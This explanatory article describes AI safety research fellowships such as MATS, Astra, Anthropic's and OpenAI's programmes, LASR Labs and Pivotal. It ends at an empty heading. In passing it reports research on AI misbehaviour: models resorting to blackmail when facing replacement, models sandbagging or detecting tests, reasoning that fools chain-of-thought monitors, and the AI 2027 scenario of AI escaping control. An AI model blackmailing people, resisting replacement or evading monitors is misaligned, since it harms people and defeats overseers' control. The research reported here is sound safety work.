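# In-person AI safety research fellowships since 2023

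## What a mentored research fellowship is and how the programmes multiplied

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. The field is small. MATS, a training programme centred on Berkeley, California, estimated that about 500 technical researchers worked in it around the start of 2024. The field was also hard to enter. When MATS surveyed some of its participants later that year, most were worried about the experience employers wanted, which at the leading AI companies could mean three to five years of engineering.

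A mentored research fellowship offers a way across that gap. A programme supports a newcomer, the fellow, in doing full-time research for roughly two to six months, usually with a stipend and a desk in an office shared with other fellows. A mentor, an experienced researcher who often works at an AI company or a safety institute, guides the work and typically meets the fellow once a week. The fellows in one run of a programme form a cohort, and by the end each should have something an employer can judge, normally a paper. LASR Labs, which runs such a programme in London, promises "a published result and evidence that you can do research" as a step towards a full-time job.

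The fellowships include some teaching, through workshops and talks, but they don't lead to a degree or guarantee a job. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does not employ the fellows who spend months working with its researchers, and it told the first applicants that it might not offer any of them a job. Several programmes counted here as in-person let some fellows work remotely.

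Mentors get research assistance and practice in supervising. The programme handles the money, housing, office space and paperwork that would otherwise discourage busy researchers from taking on a fellow.

### How MATS works

MATS started in late 2021 and became the model that later programmes copied or departed from. Its initials stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and it long called its fellows "scholars". A report for MATS by Rocket, Gil and colleagues describes the programme in the summer of 2023, just before the others spread. That summer, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, with a month of remote study, eight weeks of research in Berkeley, and an extension for some fellows. The month of study has mostly gone, but the rest of the design is recognisably the same today.

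MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. Researchers apply to mentor by filling in a form, and the programme's executives consider how far the proposed research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI, what experts they trust think of it, and how much mentoring the researcher has done. They also ask what the researcher would do without MATS, because someone who already gets good students through a university gains little from the programme. The value of adding a mentor also depends on who is already on the list, since some research directions will fail and others only work in combination. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' final presentations were on interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings. MATS planned to move to a more balanced mix of research, support mentors in AI governance, and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors.

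Money limited the number of fellows in those years, so the executives assigned places to the mentors with whom one more fellow would do the most good. An experienced mentor's eighth fellow might add less than a new mentor's first. Mentor time was also scarce. Rocket and colleagues called it the limiting constraint, and after the following winter 95% of mentors told MATS that another fellow would have taken time from their own projects.

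Applicants apply to the mentors, much as they would to PhD supervisors. They first pick one or more tracks, which are broad areas of research. Those who get through the first round choose streams within a track, each a research direction under one or more mentors. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked for a general form, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Applicants to the empirical track also faced one or two standard assessments of their research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. They then ranked the streams they wanted. Mentors read the applications in October and early November, often added interviews and tests of their own, and ranked the applicants. A matching process used both sets of rankings to decide the offers.

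Mentors used to do far more of this sifting. In 2023 one of them found no application good enough and took nobody. For the next cohort MATS bought in coding tests, but it could afford them for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. The central assessments now come before a mentor sees the application, which makes sense if mentor time is the programme's scarcest resource.

The main phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley or London. Most fellows choose Berkeley. The programme pays a stipend and computing costs, and provides housing and food. Fellows hand in a research plan along the way and present their results at a symposium at the end.

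A fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor. Other arrangements vary widely between streams. In the autumn of 2026 MATS offered a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks in which the mentors assign the project, and one on biosecurity in which the mentor leaves the choice open but will not debug code. Fellows with the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, work in its Berkeley offices and often have two or three hours of meetings a week. In the megastream of summer 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects at the start. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and whoever pitched a project became its main mentor. In the summer of 2023, MATS asked fellows how much say they had over their research direction. About a quarter reported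 total control, another quarter had picked from a list or been assigned a project, and the remaining half fell somewhere in between.

Each fellow also has a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with planning, obstacles and careers. The role grew out of a coaching service, for which Rocket and colleagues gave some persuasive reasons. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week, which they spent on technical questions. They also helped decide who could stay on after the summer, so fellows had a motive to hide difficulties from them. MATS therefore kept what fellows told the coaches from anyone who evaluated them. Research managers now meet most fellows and most mentors every week, which presumably makes that confidentiality harder to maintain. Early users liked the service moderately. In the winter of 2023–24, the median fellow credited it with 10% more work done and valued it at $1,000,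 while the median mentor valued it at $3,000.

After the main phase, fellows can apply for an extension, which brings 6 to 12 more months of funding, mentoring and office space. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's plan and presentation, and accepts roughly 80% of applicants. In January 2026, MATS said that about 75% of all fellows continue, so if both figures describe the same cohorts, nearly everyone applies. Calling MATS a ten-week programme is a little misleading, because according to MATS the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme.

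MATS offers an extension because ten weeks is seldom enough for a paper. Fellows who stayed on in 2024 told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum when the main phase ended. About three-quarters of that group later published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers, though the figure seems to be based on replies from about half of them. At the time, fellows generally had to find outside funding before MATS would extend their stay. MATS now describes the extension as fully funded.

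MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for the programme's first full-scale cohort. MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far. Between the 2022 cohort and the one planned for 2026, the number of fellows roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentors grew about fourteenfold. Part of the difference is probably due to co-mentoring, in which several senior people share a project, so the number of mentors overstates the time they give. Even so, 100 mentors is a lot of senior researchers for one summer in a field this size.

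In 2026 MATS also moved to three cohorts a year. It held its first autumn cohort from 28 September to 4 December and opened two new tracks, Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building. The other five are Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, and Systems Security. The winter cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and applications open on 17 December for a summer cohort that begins on 1 June. Most fellows stay for at least another six months, so they will still be at work when the next two cohorts arrive, and a mentor who takes part every time will have fellows from all three to supervise.

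### The other programmes

Six more programmes started, or took their present form, between late 2023 and 2026:

- October 2023: AF, billz and colleagues (2023), in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*, announced Astra, for which Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, wanted about 20 fellows from January to April 2024.
- April 2024: AI Safety Hub Labs took applications under a new name, LASR Labs, for a summer at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several safety groups share.
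- April 2024: ERA, in Cambridge, took applications for its first fellowship on AI alone, after earlier ones on existential risks in general, meaning threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity.
- April 2024: the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative had by now become Pivotal Research, as EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* records, and was moving its fellowship to London.
- Late 2024: Anthropic announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025.
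- April 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with desks at Constellation.

Only Astra and the two company fellowships were new. The three British programmes had existed before with a different name, place, terms or subject.

LASR Labs changed the least in substance. In the summer of 2023 its predecessor, run by AI Safety Hub, already had groups of three to five people working on AI safety under a supervisor, with twelve weeks to write a paper. But AI Safety Hub had no money to pay the participants, and they could work full-time or part-time. The programme became full-time and in-person, at LISA, when it was renamed LASR Labs.

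ERA grew out of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a university project started in April 2021, whose summer fellowship took mostly undergraduates in 2022. ERA took over the fellowship as a separate non-profit for 2023, when fellows could still work on biosecurity, climate change or nuclear war. In 2024 it dropped everything except AI. When asked why, ERA cited the strength of AI research in Cambridge and the careers of its AI alumni. Two of its former research managers were unconvinced. One replied that the AI fellows had been more numerous and more senior than the rest, so their later success proved little. The other, who had managed the climate fellows, gave what is probably a better explanation, that junior people can find jobs in AI safety far more easily than in work on some of the other existential risks. This manager added that the difference does not show that the AI fellowships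 did more good, because many of those fellows might have found such jobs anyway.

Pivotal changed its name, location, subjects and mentor matching in stages. Pivotal Research says that it was formerly the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) and that its 2024 fellowship was its fourth. The fellowship moved to London because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks, while many did in London, particularly at LISA. One of the two new directors came from ERA. In summer 2024, fellows could still choose biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. By the summer 2025 round, according to Pivotal Research's *Applications open*, the subjects were technical AI safety, AI governance and the overlap of AI with biology, and applicants applied to named mentors instead of waiting to be matched after admission. Having applicants choose mentors first brought Pivotal closer to the MATS design.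 MATS has since moved some way towards the earlier breadth of ERA and Pivotal with its biosecurity track.

Similar programmes include the fellowships of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), PIBBSS and the governance research group GovAI. PIBBSS looks to the sciences of natural and social systems for insight into AI. *Applications open*, GovAI's call for the summer of 2023, already offered three months in Oxford with mentorship and a stipend.

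The organisers knew that their programmes were similar. In its 2024 call, LASR Labs told applicants that there were "many similar programmes happening this summer", including MATS, Pivotal and ERA, and explained who might prefer its own teams of four. When a reader suggested that moving to London would make Pivotal less distinct from ERA and MATS, Pivotal Research largely agreed, but it did not expect trouble finding mentors, since most of them would meet their fellows online anyway. Constellation adopted the $30-an-hour stipend that MATS had just set for its own first winter programmes. Those programmes ran at the same time as the MATS winter cohort, nearby in the same city, and one MATS fellow said that without MATS the alternative would have been Astra. Constellation said, however, that the two lists of advisors had only a few names in common.

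None of this shows whether the newer programmes widened the field or divided up the people already trying to enter it. That depends on how the programmes differed in subject, place, team structure and ties to employers, and on whether they drew on the same mentors and applicants.

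## Astra and the AI company fellowships in Berkeley

Constellation, which runs Astra, is primarily a shared office for researchers and organisations working on AI safety, some visiting briefly and others staying on a continuing basis. It is a project of the Constellation Institute, a Berkeley non-profit. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, it has more than 300 visitors a week, who meet at shared meals, seminars, workshops and tabletop exercises. Constellation also runs a visiting fellowship for people who already do AI safety research full-time, a three-month residency for generalists, and an incubator that gives new organisations an office and help with operations.

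In a 2025 job advertisement, Constellation said it ran research programmes because it thought the field had a surplus of good project ideas, capable people who wanted to work on them, and experts keen to give feedback, but lacked the organisation to bring them together. This is hard to reconcile with the experience of MATS, where mentor time was the bottleneck. Organisations tend to be optimistic in job advertisements, and an expert who is glad to comment on a project may not have an hour a week to supervise it. But if Constellation was even partly right, a new fellowship could find mentors without taking them from an older one.

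### The first cohort and its critics

Astra's first cohort ran from 8 January to 1 April 2024. Constellation paid the fellows a stipend and covered their housing and travel. AF and colleagues announced Astra together with a second programme, which brought about 20 established researchers to the same office until 1 March to continue their own work and look for collaborators. The fellows would therefore share the building with a similar number of visiting researchers, as well as the people who worked there all year.

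A reader commenting on the announcement asked how to choose between Astra and MATS. Constellation answered that the main differences were the advisors and the location, without claiming to train people differently. It added that Astra fellows would be able to talk to the researchers who regularly worked from its office.

A reply on behalf of MATS put more emphasis on training. MATS wanted its fellows to become research leads, and offered them strategy workshops and a broad mix of research agendas as well as coaching and an extension. But the reply also listed subjects for which Astra was "an obviously better choice". MATS had no mentors that winter in AI governance or from Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, whose staff advised Astra fellows on broad questions about the future of AI. The reply also recommended Astra for AI ethics and for work with ARC Evals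 (now METR), which tests models for dangerous capabilities. MATS had little reason to flatter Astra, so this is good evidence that the two programmes differed outside technical research. They were more alike within technical research, and four mentors took part in both.

Other readers thought Astra was too narrow. One had expected the advisors to cover more subareas and asked whether Constellation would add to the list. Constellation replied that it might add a few people in the following weeks and that some advisors had chosen not to appear on the website, and asked which subareas the reader had in mind. A commenter then complained in more detail that most of the advisors seemed to work on interpretability or on evaluations and demonstrations, or to see the alignment problem in a way that was "strongly Paul-Christiano-like". Paul Christiano is a pioneer of training AI from human feedback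 who founded the Alignment Research Center, and his ideas had shaped much of the technical work around Berkeley.

A follow-up commenter said two kinds of research were missing. One was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to reason and pursue goals. The other was the approach of the researcher Davidad, who wants to check an AI's behaviour against a formal model of the world. Constellation did not respond to these examples in the thread. The commenter only partly shared the complaint, having noticed advisors interested in s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale. This person added that very few researchers of the missing kinds existed and that they might not have been able to advise.

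Given the governance and ethics advisors MATS had pointed out, the complaint was fairer as a criticism of Astra's technical side than of the whole programme. It still partly holds there. In 2026, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offered machine learning research on core topics such as alignment, evaluations, scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that are hard for people to check) and AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried). That description leaves little room for agent foundations, and five of the 11 empirical mentors work at Redwood Research.

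### The project that became *AI 2027*

The best-known project of the first cohort was a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, and it involved no machine learning experiments. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began writing it as Astra fellows with Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then a governance researcher at OpenAI. It was published in April 2025 as *AI 2027*, which describes in detail how AI systems might take over AI research, become far more capable than people and escape human control. In one of its two endings the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other its developers slow down and regain control.

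In a testimonial for Constellation, Lifland and Dean give Astra much of the credit. They say they first worked with Kokotajlo through the programme and, after it ended, co-founded the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario. Kokotajlo is the project's executive director. Lifland, Dean and two of their colleagues are now Astra mentors.

Constellation naturally chose a success for its testimonial, and nobody can say what the three would have done without Astra. Kokotajlo had published a year-by-year forecast of this kind in 2021, so he might well have written another. Astra more likely contributed the collaborators and three months in which to start. MATS had no governance mentors that winter, so it did not offer an equivalent. The case therefore supports the view that Astra added something to the field, at least in its first year and in this subject. *AI 2027* came out a full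 year after the cohort finished, which also shows how hard it is to judge a fellowship's results when it ends.

### Astra since January 2026

Constellation did not start a second Astra cohort for 21 months. In the 2025 job advertisement, it said it had "previously" run Astra and described its work with outside programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. At the time, it was hosting and supporting Anthropic's fellows but had none of its own.

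Applications for the second cohort opened on 28 August 2025. The fellows started on 5 January 2026 and finished at the end of March, with an extension to the end of June. Constellation said this time it wanted to place more people in the most influential jobs and help fellows launch new projects on neglected problems. Support for founders became a regular part of the program, with advice on business operations, communications, hiring and fundraising.

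The third cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation held separate calls for Astra's two streams, which are broad divisions of the programme and much larger than streams at MATS. In the empirical stream, Constellation first pairs fellows with mentors. The host organisation then pitches projects to the fellows, and each fellow chooses one with their mentor. Earlier work by Astra fellows includes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, and research on capabilities elicitation, which means finding out the most a model can do.

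The other stream covers strategy and governance. Most of its fellows also work on a mentor's priorities, but Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* allows a small number who meet a high bar to pursue their own research. It suggests subjects such as how to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands, or how to get governments and AI companies to adopt good strategy.

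Constellation looks for different people in the two streams. Empirical applicants need strong Python and a basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, though some mentors prefer more. They take a coding exercise, then work tests and an interview. For strategy and governance, Constellation wants people who already know the catastrophic risks from AI well and can work on problems that nobody has defined. Individual mentors may set these applicants a work test or ask for writing samples before the interview. Constellation says Astra applicants need no previous experience in AI safety, which is more plausible for the empirical stream than for strategy and governance.

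Both streams require at least two references, and Constellation encourages applicants to include someone from its own network when possible. This is sensible because Constellation learns more from a referee whose judgement it knows than from a stranger. But the practice must also favour people who have already spent time around Berkeley or in another fellowship, which works somewhat against the aim of bringing in outsiders.

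Fellows have weekly meetings with their mentor and with a research manager, much as at MATS. The research manager's job is somewhat different, because Constellation advertised for managers who would combine coaching with performance management, help place people in full-time jobs, and perhaps contribute enough to a paper to deserve authorship. Fellows have more reason to hide difficulties from a coach who also manages their performance, a problem MATS tried to avoid by making coaching confidential. But a manager who knows the research that well can probably describe the fellow to an employer better than a confidential coach could.

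Fellows work in the Berkeley office, though those based in Britain can use a second hub at LISA in London. Constellation considers remote work only in rare cases. It treats the office as one of the main benefits, and some fellows agree. Martin Soto, who now works at the UK AI Security Institute, says his many conversations with his mentor and others at Constellation gave him knowledge and opportunities.

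### Who hopes to hire Astra's fellows

Constellation tells applicants that it expects many fellows to join organisations taking part in Astra, and that it connects others with jobs elsewhere in its network. Aryan Bhatt, for example, was a fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, then took a job at Redwood, where he now runs a team. He also mentors for Astra. Michael Chen worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. For such organisations, Astra also serves as a long job trial, and Constellation bears much of the cost. It is a better trial for the fellow than an interview, too, since each side sees how the other works.

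Constellation lists 34 mentors for the strategy and governance stream, 13 of whom work at Coefficient Giving, a funder. The next largest groups are five from the Safe AI Forum and four from the AI Futures Project. Grantmakers are reasonable teachers of strategy because they have to compare many problems and judge which matter most. Constellation also includes grantmaking in the experience it would like applicants to have.

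But Coefficient Giving may also employ some of the fellows its staff advise, and anyone who founds an AI safety organisation after Astra is likely to consider asking it for money. A founder who has spent five months working with one of its staff would presumably have an advantage. The same fellow may feel some pressure to choose a problem that the funder already thinks important. More than a third of the strategy mentors come from this one grantmaker, so the stream could reinforce the grantmaker's view of the field, even if every mentor tries to be open-minded.

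### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic's programme grew out of about a dozen less formal projects that it had completed with external collaborators in the year before the announcement. Anthropic concluded that supporting technical people new to safety research could speed up work on its own priorities. It aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career professionals and wanted each fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

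The programme began as a small pilot and is now one of the larger fellowships. Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% of them had published work from their time there. The programme now lasts four months and has several cohorts a year.

All 15 possible mentors Anthropic listed for its May and July 2026 cohorts were its own researchers. They included Jan Leike, who formerly co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, and Nicholas Carlini, who is known for breaking the defences of machine learning systems. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with them, but the projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities. The MATS megastream also begins with pitches, but they come from several organisations.

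The fellows, who are not employees, mostly use tools available outside the company, such as open-source models and public APIs. Anthropic does not require a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. Applicants to the safety programme must be fluent in Python. They also need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because the company does not sponsor visas for fellows. Astra offers visa support, so it can accept some people whom Anthropic has to turn away.

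Anthropic has also broadened its programme. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes how it began with AI safety and now has five workstreams: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes, and advances in it can make models more capable without making them safer. In January 2026 Anthropic said the programme's purpose was to accelerate AI safety research, but for the economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027, it describes the purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent". The total of 200 may therefore include people whose work had little to do with safety.

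### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI's pilot is younger and has not yet finished its first cohort. OpenAI calls the fellows external researchers and assigns its own staff to mentor them. The pilot's priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. OpenAI invited people from computer science, social science, cybersecurity and human-computer interaction. It asked fellows to produce a substantial result by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems.

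According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI posted the announcement on social media hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in a tax filing. OpenAI may well have chosen the day with the article in mind, but it could hardly have arranged mentors, an application process and desks at Constellation in a few hours. There is more reason to doubt that outside fellows can make up for the lost internal teams. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, points out that such fellows usually have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use their findings.

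### One recruiter for several programmes

Constellation links the two company fellowships to each other and to Astra. Anthropic called Constellation its "official recruiting partner" for its May and July 2026 cohorts. Constellation managed the applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace where many of the fellows would work. OpenAI directed applicants' questions to an address at Constellation, which suggests that Constellation helped with its recruitment too. The deadline for both OpenAI's fellowship and Astra's strategy and governance stream was 3 May 2026, and both programmes run from September to February.

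Constellation also puts some of the companies' mentors on Astra's list. The only mentors from AI companies among the 11 empirical mentors are Joe Benton of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI. Constellation marks them with an asterisk because they take part through their own company's fellowship. An applicant who chose Astra to work with one of them would presumably end up in that company's programme. When Constellation advertised the January 2026 round, in a listing also titled *Astra Fellowship*, it promised guidance from mentors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without making this distinction.

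The three programmes may compete for the same applicants, but Constellation has an interest in all of them and could suggest another programme to a strong candidate who does not suit the first. The drawback is that Constellation's judgement of candidates could carry weight in several places, so a person it underrates may lose more than one opportunity. The programmes also share mentors, so adding up their mentor lists would count Benton, Wang and Korbak twice.

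The arrangement does not cover Anthropic's economics and policy workstream. Anthropic takes applications for it through its own job posting and offers those fellows shared workspaces in San Francisco.

### What an employer's programme offers and what it may narrow

A company fellowship gives newcomers access to people who work on the most capable models, money for computing, and a chance to impress a large employer. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company. The company can also put fellows' research to use quickly. One fellow developed a way to respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by using only a handful of examples to block whole classes of similar attacks. Anthropic says this became a key part of the protections for models it considers potentially more dangerous. An independent researcher with the same idea would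 have had to persuade the company to try it.

Fellows at the AI companies have a narrower choice of research questions. Anthropic's safety fellows do empirical work that matches the company's priorities, and OpenAI is especially interested in empirically grounded research. Neither programme gives its ordinary fellows much access to the company's internal workings. A fellow who uses only public interfaces cannot examine how the company trains or monitors its models, although a mentor may know a great deal about both. The fellowships are therefore a poor way to hold the companies to account.

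A fellow who hopes for a job also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The published work gives some reassurance. Anthropic's fellows took part in a study that tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated offices, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some from every developer, including Anthropic's Claude, behaved harmfully, in some cases by resorting to blackmail. Anthropic still advertises the study to new applicants. But a company can more easily publicise a flaw that every developer's models share than a bad decision of its own. The companies' lists of successful papers don't show how they treat projects about their own bad decisions, so that evidence would have to come from fellows who proposed one.

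Anthropic has recently started programmes that give participants more access to the company. In autumn 2026, it invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency, preferably in its San Francisco offices, on problems that its researchers outline. The *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role is a four-month position for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. These fellows get internal evaluation tools, which the main fellowship does not promise. In return, they spend much of their time testing and improving how well Claude reasons in their fields, which is more directly useful to Anthropic's product.

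Astra's fellows also depend on their hosts' priorities, but they have many more hosts to choose from, and a few can work without one. *AI 2027* would have been difficult to place in either company programme, because it was a forecast with no experiments and centres on a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, that races ahead of its rivals and, in one ending, loses control of its models. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI when he began advising the fellows who helped him write it, and he could do so because an independent organisation had admitted them.

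## LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA in London and Cambridge

No AI company runs LASR Labs, Pivotal or ERA, although some of their mentors work for AI companies. All three expect a piece of written research at the end, and they differ mainly in who chooses the topic. LASR Labs offers fellows a handful of projects, and they work on one as a team. Pivotal applicants choose a mentor and that mentor's line of research when they apply. ERA admits people first, then helps them develop their own question and looks for a mentor to suit it.

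### A team paper at LASR Labs

Applications for the LASR Labs cohort that starts on 11 January 2027 closed on 20 September 2026. Candidates then faced a skills assessment and an interview, with offers due in November. When they applied, they did not know who their mentors, whom LASR Labs calls supervisors, would be. The programme could only name supervisors from recent rounds, who came from places such as Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Cambridge and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Applicants therefore have to trust the programme to find good mentors, and the programme has to select on general ability because no mentor can yet judge who would suit a project.

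The ability LASR Labs looks for is mostly technical. For the spring 2025 cohort, it wanted strong quantitative skills and "at least some machine learning experience". By the next call, it wanted machine learning engineering experience. It still has no formal requirements, and its past fellows include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety.

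In the first of the 13 weeks, which LASR Labs calls week 0, fellows study and criticise the projects on offer before anyone starts work on them. LASR Labs thinks that learning to judge which projects are promising usually takes years, and that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. At the end of the week, staff use the fellows' project preferences to form teams of three or four, each with a mentor.

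Every project has to address a concrete threat model, meaning a specific account of how an AI system could cause catastrophic harm. Recent teams have studied whether models can detect that they are being tested, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Some projects in earlier cohorts were more theoretical, including one on alignment in reinforcement learning.

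The team has the remaining 12 weeks to write a paper and submit it to a conference or workshop, or at least release it as a preprint. LASR Labs provides career coaching, workshops on writing and engineering, and what it calls "accountability and productivity assistance". In 2026 it added guidance on automating research. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of £230,010 for the programme, enough for about 20 stipends at the 2025 rate.

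### The papers from LASR Labs

In 2023, four of the five teams got papers into workshops at NeurIPS or into ICLR, both major machine learning conferences. In 2024, according to LASR Labs, NeurIPS workshops accepted all five teams' papers. The three papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025 are a more impressive result, because workshops often take preliminary work.

The most prominent of the three, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), came from the summer 2024 cohort and examined sparse autoencoders, a popular tool in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "latents", each of which ideally stands for one concept that a person can recognise. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce the activity accurately while using as few latents as possible.

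The team tested this on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not respond to the word "short". A second latent, specific to "short", carried the information about the S instead. Training favors using one latent in place of two, but this left the more general latent with an arbitrary gap. The team called this absorption and found it in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Someone who relied on a single latent to detect deception could therefore miss cases without knowing it.

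The fellows seem to have found absorption during the 12-week programme or soon after, but more than a year passed before NeurIPS chose *A is for Absorption* for an oral presentation in 2025. In the abstract of the 2024 NeurIPS workshop version, Chanin and colleagues only suggested that the pressure to use few latents was the underlying problem. The later version includes an artificial example with four known features, in which absorption appears once one feature occurs only alongside another, and a proof that absorption lowers the quantity that training tries to minimise.

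The other two papers came from the spring 2025 cohort. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a chatbot could cause serious harm, for example by giving bad medical advice. Probes are very simple classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity. The chatbot already produces this activity when it answers, so a probe adds almost no computation, far less than having a second language model read every conversation.

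The team used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples, tried six probe designs on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six outside datasets. The best probes scored above 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was about as good as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the computation. When the team allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, the probes caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. The team therefore recommended probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

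GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked a sample by hand and report that people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. The fellows also wrote trick questions, and the probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency".

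The third paper, *CoT Red-Handed*, is about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Arnav, Bernabeu Perez and colleagues, 2025) lists five fellows on the team, with Mary Phuong as their mentor, so LASR Labs does not always keep to its limit of four.

### What a team gains and loses

Teams can take on larger projects, such as the probe paper. A single newcomer would struggle to build a training set, prepare six test sets, compare six probe designs with a range of language models and write up the results in 12 weeks, but four people can divide the work. Teams also let a mentor with time for only one project train four fellows instead of one, which matters because mentor time is scarce in the field.

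Fellows also learn from each other. One from the 2024 cohort wrote that the team made faster progress than a person would alone, though LASR Labs chose that comment for its own publicity. The probe paper's acknowledgements are better evidence. In them, McKenzie and colleagues thank four of the five fellows on the *CoT Red-Handed* team, who were busy with their own paper, for comments on early drafts.

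The main drawback is that fellows lose control over their research question. Someone who arrives with their own idea has to set it aside, and they may be matched to a project that was not their first choice. If a project fails, it fails for three or four people at once. Credit is also harder to assign, since the absorption paper and the probe paper each have four fellows as equal first authors. An employer can see that each fellow contributed to a good paper, but not who had the important ideas or who could lead a project alone. The mentor's reference therefore probably matters more for these fellows than for someone who has written a paper alone.

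LASR Labs recommends its programme to people who want to learn about many kinds of project, focus on an academic-style paper and work in a team "with an emphasis on group accountability". It would suit a physicist or software engineer who doesn't yet know which part of AI safety to enter. Someone with a settled interest would do better at a fellowship where they can choose a mentor who shares it.

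### Choosing a mentor at Pivotal

Applicants to Pivotal Research start with the list of mentors. For the summer 2026 cohort, they filled in a main form and a separate section for each mentor they wanted. Pivotal expected the main form to take most people less than an hour and each mentor section to take 15 to 30 minutes. It had shortened the form after a calculation of when applying is worthwhile showed how much of a burden the time was for many applicants. Shortlisted candidates then had a short video interview, a work task specific to the mentor, and a personal interview.

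Successful applicants spent nine weeks at LISA, from 29 June to 28 August, in a cohort of about 25. Each worked on a project with an outside mentor and had weekly one-to-one meetings with the mentor and with a research manager. Fellows keep ownership of their research. They usually produce a paper or policy brief, often 10 to 20 pages long, although some write blog posts instead.

Pivotal covers technical safety, governance and policy, technical AI governance, and the overlap of AI with biology. tilmanr's *Pivotal Research* (2025), a page on the forum LessWrong, collects posts connected with the programme. One is about whether sparse autoencoders can reveal sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Another is about how Chinese-language media first covered *AI 2027*. LASR Labs takes only technical projects, so it would not have accepted the second.

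Pivotal Research used to match fellows with mentors after admitting them. According to one of its job advertisements, research managers reviewed fellows' proposals, helped refine the projects and then found mentors for them. Pivotal announced a change to this order in March 2025.

Pivotal Research said it made the change so that projects would have a clear scope from the start and guidance would come from researchers who had already thought carefully about which contributions would be most valuable. Both are good reasons in a nine-week programme, where a fellow who takes two weeks to choose a question has lost more than a fifth of the time. The new order also reduces the risk of admitting someone and then failing to find them a suitable mentor. A year later, Pivotal told applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than their overall background.

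However, the list of mentors limits what fellows can study. A good applicant whose question interests none of the mentors has to change the question or apply elsewhere. Newcomers also have to judge which mentor's research is promising, largely from short profiles. LASR Labs considers this judgement so difficult that it devotes all of week 0 to it, whereas Pivotal's applicants have to make it before they are admitted.

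### Pivotal's extensions and the longer programme

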